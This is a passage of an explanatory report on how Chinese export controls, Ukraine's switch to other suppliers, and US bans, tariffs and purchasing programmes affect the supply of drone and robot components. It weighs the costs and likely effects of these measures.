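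Customs checks could also slow down parts that need no licence. If a product falls just outside the limits, the exporter must still declare its specifications, and customs officers hold the shipment while they resolve any doubts. For American buyers, the newly listed motors and propellers probably now go through the strict review too, because the August order applies to whatever is on the dual-use list.

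Russia buys the same kinds of parts, and the rules formally apply to it equally. The Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews (2026) reported that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, welcomed the licence requirement for jet engines that Russia uses in faster versions of its Shahed attack drones, but pointed out that the rules don't cover Russia's jam-resistant antennas, navigation modules and stabilised cameras. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) adds that Russia might simply get the Chinese government's approval, while Ukraine could face delays, inspections and higher costs.

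### Ukraine's search for other suppliers

Ukraine is the longest wartime test of how a buyer can respond to restricted supplies. According to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, the country relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. At the start of 2024, nearly 90% of its imported drone parts still came directly from China. Kullab, citing Ukrainian customs data, reports that this share fell to 28% in the first eight months of 2026.

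The fall is large, but the data overstate it, because many parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China and re-exported from Poland or the Czech Republic. Nobody has published a figure for this transshipment, but if a third of the imports now recorded as coming from other countries were really Chinese, China's true share would be 52% (28% plus a third of 72%). The 28% figure also covers only imports, so a motor wound in Kyiv with Chinese magnets isn't counted, although the magnets themselves may be.

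Three years ago Vyriy, a Ukrainian maker of attack drones, bought nearly 90% of its components from China. Its founder now says that 70% to 80% are made in Ukraine. Local suppliers have a military advantage as well as a political one, because they can redesign a part within days of a request from the front, while a change can take months through a foreign supply chain. That advantage and the size of wartime orders would have encouraged some of the switch even if China had not restricted supplies.

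The Chinese parts that Ukrainian companies still use are the hardest to replace. The companies assemble batteries from imported cells and wind motors around imported magnets. They design their own thermal cameras, which let a pilot see at night, but import the infrared sensors and lenses. A dozen manufacturers told Kullab that cells, magnets, chips and thermal sensors still come largely from China. Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems, said that a camera cannot be made without the remaining 5 percent of Chinese content.

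Taganskyi could build the cameras entirely from European parts, but he could not build enough of them. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, and Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. Even if Europe sold all its sensors to Ukraine, they would meet only 15% of the need, and European armed forces want sensors too.

The European Union seems to have accepted the problem for now. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine had secured an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* describes the exemption as a waiver of the bloc's procurement rules. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has had more than four years to find other suppliers, so it would hardly have asked for a waiver if it had good alternatives.

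### Delay more often than a halt

China's government says that nearly all of these measures are meant to protect national security and meet its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. Its foreign ministry says that China opposes the military use of civilian drones and takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports. In MOFCOM's published answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson said the November changes were made because some once-advanced drones had become ordinary consumer products, and promised to approve applications that meet the rules.

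Non-proliferation fits the November rules fairly well, since they apply to every country and relax some limits. It fits the measures against the United States less well, because on its own it doesn't explain why a motor bound for Ohio should need stricter review than one bound for Brazil. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list following US expansion* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the June ban a response to Washington's expansion of its list of Chinese military companies. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, told an interviewer that the Chinese are "slightly on Russia's side", meaning more willing to help Russia than Ukraine, though not by supplying weapons directly.

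So far, Chinese restrictions have usually caused delays and extra costs. Skydio rationed batteries for about half a year, Tesla had to negotiate over magnets, and Ukraine kept increasing its drone output. These cases are evidence that a Chinese restriction would not stop Western production overnight.

But China has never tried to cut off a whole country completely, and none of these cases happened during a war with China. It wanted to keep its customers and reach a trade deal with the United States. Its licensing rules left room for intermediaries, who have been essential to Ukraine. In a war over Taiwan, China would have much less reason to tolerate them, and the June ban already forbids resale to ten companies through third countries. Chinese officials would struggle to police every trader in Warsaw, but they could cut China's exports to Poland.

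Buyers also had time to switch to substitutes. Ukraine reduced its direct purchases over more than two years while Chinese parts continued to arrive, so its factories could test each substitute before relying on it. In a sudden cut-off, factories would have to make the switch without Chinese parts still arriving.

### How long a stockpile would last

Ukraine's figures allow a rough estimate of what a full cut-off would do. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian drone maker, told Kullab that using only Western parts might make drones up to 60% more expensive and reduce output by about the same proportion. Ukraine's target of seven million attack drones a year is about 583,000 a month, so losing 60% would leave a gap of 350,000 a month. If Ukraine had a reserve of one million finished drones (an assumed figure), it would fill the gap for a little under three months. Covering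 a full year would take 4.2 million.

Yakovenko's figure is one executive's upper estimate, and higher prices alone would not account for it. If drones cost 60% more and the budget stayed the same, Ukraine could buy 37.5% fewer. The rest of the estimated 60% loss would have to come from shortages of parts that nobody could supply at any reasonable price. With only the 37.5% loss, the gap would be about 219,000 drones a month, and the same reserve would last four and a half months. Extra funding from allies could shrink that part of the gap, but it would not supply the 3.4 million missing thermal sensors.

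The estimate also describes production after the switch, whereas in the first weeks of a cut-off, a factory that has run out of even one part makes nothing. If all production stopped, the million drones would last less than two months.

It would be better to stockpile the few components that take longest to replace than finished drones, because designs on the Ukrainian front change quickly and a year-old drone may be useless if its radio frequencies are now jammed. Magnets and infrared lenses keep for years and fit many designs. Battery cells are harder to stockpile because they slowly lose capacity, so a government would have to keep using the old ones and buying replacements. As long as it bought those from China, the reserve would still depend on Chinese supply.

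## What US bans, tariffs and purchasing programmes have achieved

US policy on Chinese drones and robots has two aims, which the public debate often merges. One is to stop Chinese equipment from spying on Americans or being sabotaged from abroad. The other is to ensure that the United States can build drones if China stops selling parts. Chinese motors pose little spying risk because they contain no software and can't send footage, but drones can't fly without motors. A finished DJI drone might leak pictures of the bridge it is inspecting, but the US military would lose nothing if DJI stopped selling drones, because the law already bars the military from buying them.

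The aims can also conflict. Stockpiling Chinese parts now may be the cheapest protection against a cut-off, but tariffs and bans make it harder.

| Measure | Main aim | How it works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 defence act | Security | Bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese electronics | In force |
| American Security Drone Act | Security | Applies similar limits to other federal agencies and grants | In force |
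| Covered List, drones | Both | Blocks new foreign models | In force, with exemptions extended to 2028 |
| Covered List, robots | Security | Blocks new foreign humanoids and quadrupeds | In force, with a first waiver granted |
| Section 232 tariffs | Both | Tax imported drones and components | In force since September; more components from February 2027 |
| Drone Dominance | Supply | Places large military orders | Under way |

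### Limits on government purchases

The 2020 defence act bars the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones, or drones from elsewhere that contain certain Chinese parts, including flight controllers, radios, cameras and gimbals. These handle data or commands, or hold the parts that do. Congress left out motors and battery cells, so the act did little to secure the supply of either.

The American Security Drone Act, passed in December 2023, extended the approach to the rest of the federal government. Since December 2025 it has also generally stopped state and local agencies from spending federal grants on Chinese drones. A police department can still buy one with its own money if its state allows it.

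War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) credits the 2020 limits with the growth of American flight-stack makers, which suggests that a purchasing ban can create suppliers of whatever it covers. Motors, which the limits left out, are still a weakness. But flight stacks were easier to start making in the United States anyway, because a start-up can design a circuit board without a supply of rare earths. The same survey also counts almost as many American companies in motors as in flight stacks. The Pentagon closed the loophole for Chinese motors shortly before the survey appeared in June, which should provide a better test.

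Separately, the Pentagon put DJI on a list of alleged Chinese military companies in 2022, and DJI challenged the listing in court two years later. The Pentagon is already barred from contracting with listed companies. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027. On 14 August 2026 an appeals court sent the case back to a lower court, which had relied only on unclassified evidence. The appeals judges found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry.

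DJI called the ruling "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation", according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). It describes itself as a non-military company and condemns the use of its drones in combat. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the company is still on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence. Even if DJI wins the case, the Pentagon could not buy its drones, because the 2020 act would still apply. DJI has also challenged the Covered List ban on its new models.

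### The ban on new foreign drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most wireless devices before anyone can import or sell them. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that it cannot authorise. It acted on a finding by national security agencies, which cited spying and damage to the American drone industry.

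The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised. But any new variant needs fresh authorisation, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. The ban will therefore have more effect each year as DJI's American range ages.

This design serves the security aim poorly, since any DJI drone that leaks data today can continue to do so. It doesn't serve the supply aim especially well either. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a shift from restricting particular high-risk suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign technology. An American company building drones in Taiwan and a Chinese company building them in Shenzhen both need an exemption, although a factory in Taiwan would help replace Chinese supply.

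The FCC (2026) counts motors and batteries as critical components, but its ban works by refusing authorisation, which generic batteries, and presumably simple motors, are unlikely to have needed. The parts for which Americans depend most on China may therefore be the easiest to keep importing. The FCC still has some indirect influence, because a drone company that wants an individual exemption must plan to make all its critical components in the United States, including those that need no authorisation.

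In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones and components on the Pentagon's Blue List and products that count as domestic under federal "Buy American" rules. Those rules generally require a product to be made in the US, with domestic components accounting for more than 65% of the total component cost. A drone with $1,000 of components could therefore include almost $350 of foreign ones, which might cover its motors and battery. The exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the FCC extended them to 2028. The FCC also exempted very cheap toy drones in June, according to *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones* (Werner, 2026).

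Enforcement depends heavily on applicants' honesty. They certify that their products are not foreign-made, but the FCC does not ask for specific evidence. China Economic Review's *Drone wars* (2026) describes Anzu Robotics, a company registered in Texas that makes its drones in Malaysia, allegedly with DJI parts. In August the US government was considering banning its drones too.

In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a ban on sales of foreign military-grade drones and, in a separate notice, proposed to stop imports and marketing of already authorised equipment from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG. The drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht, writing in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), stresses that the nine-company proposal would not make it illegal to fly equipment people already own. But it would end the sale of older models that the December ban did not cover.

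### Robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC applied the same approach to new foreign humanoid and quadruped robots. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* reports that a White House task force had found "a cybersecurity risk that threatens the security of critical infrastructure". The House of Representatives has backed a ban on military use of Chinese robots, similar to the 2020 act's ban on drones.

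The security argument is probably stronger for robots than for drones. A humanoid can carry cameras and microphones around a factory all day, and anyone who took control of it could injure people. The supply argument is weaker, because keeping out finished Chinese robots doesn't supply American robot makers with gears or magnets.

The robot ban will also have exceptions. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports the first waiver. If the FCC grants waivers mostly to allied companies, the ban will in practice restrict China, but if it grants few, American buyers will lose Japanese and European robots as well.

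### The tariffs of August 2026

The president can impose Section 232 tariffs on national security grounds. For the drone tariffs, the White House proclamation cites concerns that drone software sends data to foreign manufacturers in a way that operators cannot control, and that American industry might not be able to expand fast enough in a war.

Since 3 September, importers have paid a 100% tariff on docking stations, some critical components, drones with thermal cameras and drones with a maximum take-off weight above 25 kg. The tariff on lighter drones without thermal cameras is 25%. A 25% tariff on another group of components will start on 9 February 2027, to give American factories time to expand. Products that were already approved on the Blue List or had individual FCC exemptions are also free of the duties until February. *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and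 Their Parts*, another Wiley alert, notes that certain parts for heavy-lift farm and military drones are excluded.

A tariff on components partly undoes the protection that a tariff on finished drones gives American assemblers. Suppose a foreign drone costs $1,000, of which $500 is components. A 25% tariff raises its price to $1,250. An American company that imports the same components untaxed can match that price while spending $750 on everything else, 50% more than its foreign rival's $500. If the components are also taxed at 25%, they cost $625, which leaves $625 for everything else, only 25% more than the rival spends. The component tariff therefore halves the assembler's advantage, though it helps American component makers.

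The tariffs on allied drones also encourage manufacturers in other countries to avoid Chinese parts. The maximum is 10% for British products and 15% for those from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. To qualify, importers must certify that substantially all the critical components and technology come from those places or the United States. For a light French drone without a thermal camera, Chinese parts raise the tariff from 15% to 25%, which a manufacturer might accept. For a $10,000 drone with a thermal camera, they raise it from $1,500 to $10,000, which is a powerful incentive to avoid them, although thermal cameras are among the hardest parts to make without China.

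A company that promises to build or expand an American drone factory can import parts and equipment free of these tariffs during construction, in proportion to the factory's expected output. Construction must take place before 20 January 2029. This exemption seems the best-designed part of the policy, because it lets a new factory use foreign parts while it develops substitutes. But it only helps if the Commerce Department checks that the factory stops needing foreign parts.

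On the day of the proclamation, the government also made it easier for American companies to sell commercial drones abroad by loosening its export controls (DLA Piper, *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs*, 2026). Foreign orders could help American factories reach the volumes they need to cut costs.

### Orders for drones and money for magnets

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to give manufacturers a reason to expand. In late 2025, the Pentagon set out a plan to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones in four rounds over roughly two years. It intended to buy 30,000 from 12 companies in the first round, at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 from five companies in the last, at about $2,300 each.

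The price target is ambitious but not absurd. Raising cumulative output from 30,000 drones to 300,000 takes about 3.3 doublings, so costs would have to fall by about a fifth with each doubling to reach $2,300. The engineer Theodore Wright found roughly that rate for labour costs in aircraft factories in the 1930s. The rule against Chinese motors makes the target harder to reach, since non-Chinese motor magnets cost far more.

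The orders are large for American companies but small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. The opening round alone equals more than 60% of the 48,000 drones a year that the three leading US manufacturers could make in mid-2025. Ukraine's factories would make 300,000 attack drones in 16 days at the country's target rate for 2026.

DJI does not publish its production figures, so any comparison with China has to be indirect. In the Remote ID counts, DJI leads Skydio by nearly a hundred to one. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that American companies would have to grow enormously to match Chinese ones even in the US market.

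Government funding for magnet production addresses the supply problem more directly than the import bans do. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company. It also guaranteed the company a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths used in magnets. If the market price falls to $60, the government pays the remaining $50, so Chinese producers can't bankrupt the company by cutting prices.

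The Pentagon also committed to ensuring buyers for all the magnets from a new plant. The plant is due to start in 2028 and should bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, more than 17 times the 576 tonnes that Tollast and Dewhirst estimated Ukrainian and NATO drones might need in 2027. Carmakers and other buyers will want most of the magnets, but drones need so little that the military could reserve enough. Batteries and motors don't yet have a public guarantee on that scale.

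### Costs to police and fire departments

American police, fire and rescue agencies fly roughly 25,000 DJI drones, according to an estimate in Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate*. Some states restricted these drones before the federal government acted. Florida stopped its public agencies from flying Chinese models, and Tennessee stopped its agencies from buying DJI drones.

DroneXL (2025) collected some of the resulting prices. Agencies in North Carolina reported paying $15,000 for an approved drone in place of a $2,600 DJI model, nearly six times as much. The fire department in Seminole County, Florida, paid $10,000 to $15,000 for replacements, compared with about $2,500 for DJI equivalents.

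These comparisons probably exaggerate the typical price difference. DJI's Matrice 30T, which many agencies use for thermal imaging, costs $11,656 to $13,481. A department that replaced a $2,500 camera drone with a $15,000 American thermal drone may therefore have paid partly for a better machine. The sheriff in Lee County, Florida, asked for $150,000 to replace 38 drones, or about $3,950 each. Replacing all 25,000 DJI drones would cost about $99 million at that price and $375 million at $15,000 each.

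Either sum is small for the federal government, but local agencies have to find the money. DroneXL reported that Florida gave no replacement funding to wildlife agencies, forestry services or cities that used drones for inspections. Manatee County, whose smallest quadcopters cost $500 in 2024, also had to replace its Chinese models, according to Your Observer's *Drone replacement costs add to Manatee County expenses*.

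Restrictions on drones also affect emergency services. William Marsiglio, a fire battalion chief in Virginia, told the FCC that his crews had had "life-safety wins because of the drone being on scene". *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026) reports that he was one of more than 3,000 people who urged regulators not to restrict such equipment. *Police concerned about ban on Chinese-made drones* (Einhorn and Versprille, 2025) reports that some police groups warned the federal ban could threaten national security by grounding thousands of drones. That overstates the effect of the FCC's action, since agencies can keep flying the drones they own. The groups have a better case against state laws like Florida's.

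### Whether the restrictions help

The Commerce Department argues for protection because cheap imports and unfair trade practices discourage American companies from investing. If tariffs and bans reserve the home market for American companies, those companies can build larger factories, which should make drones more cheaply. DJI's rise shows how much production volume matters. FCC chairman Brendan Carr makes the same case more loosely when he promises to "unleash American drone dominance".

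But the protected market may be too small for US manufacturers to reach scale. If public safety agencies replaced all 25,000 of their DJI drones over five years, they would buy 5,000 a year, about a tenth of the annual capacity the three leading US manufacturers already had in mid-2025. Hobbyists might provide more volume, but many would presumably keep an old DJI drone or give up the hobby before paying several times as much for a replacement. Military orders and exports therefore look more important than the bans for reaching scale.

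Tariffs alone are unlikely to close the price gap between DJI and American drones. A 25% tariff would add at most $650 to the price of a $2,600 drone, and raising the price to $15,000 would take a tariff of nearly 480%. The 100% rate matters more for thermal drones, where DJI's prices are closer to American ones, but fire crews use those drones to find people in the dark.

Restricting robots early avoids some of these problems. The US restricted drones after police and farmers had come to rely on DJI, whereas few Americans own a humanoid. An early ban therefore takes little away from them and gives American robot makers a chance to grow before a Chinese company dominates the market. But Chinese companies can still grow by selling at home and in other countries. American factories might also adopt robots more slowly because the cheapest new models are unavailable, which would be a serious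 setback if robots soon start building more robots.

Business groups that usually support the FCC's deregulation have objected to its import restrictions, according to Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes*. The broader objection is that the bans remove products before substitutes exist, raise costs and invite China to restrict parts in return. China's June sanctions on American drone and magnet companies, which it called a response to US blacklisting, support the point about retaliation. The FCC has limited the disruption by leaving existing models on sale and exempting many others, but each exemption reduces the pressure on companies to change suppliers and so slows the transition.

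Beijing rejects the security case. In a 2024 statement carried by ABC News, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, opposed "frequent illegal sanctions" on Chinese companies "on the grounds of so-called national security". DJI called for a US technical intelligence agency to audit its products.

An audit would be useful because it could test the White House's claim that operators can't control where their data goes. If they can, a police department could keep its DJI drones and manage the risk. But even if the audit found no problems, DJI could change the software in a later update. The audit also wouldn't show whether Americans can get motors during a crisis.

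Most of these measures are too new to judge by their results. The tariffs on drones are three months old, and the delayed tariff on components hasn't started. The Commerce Department must update the president on drone imports by 11 December 2026, but factories that qualify for tariff relief may not be finished until 2029. Neither low American output in 2026 nor a list of planned factories can therefore show whether the policy has worked. Better evidence of success would be American companies delivering drones in the hundreds of thousands, at close to the Pentagon's target price, with motors whose magnets never passed through China.
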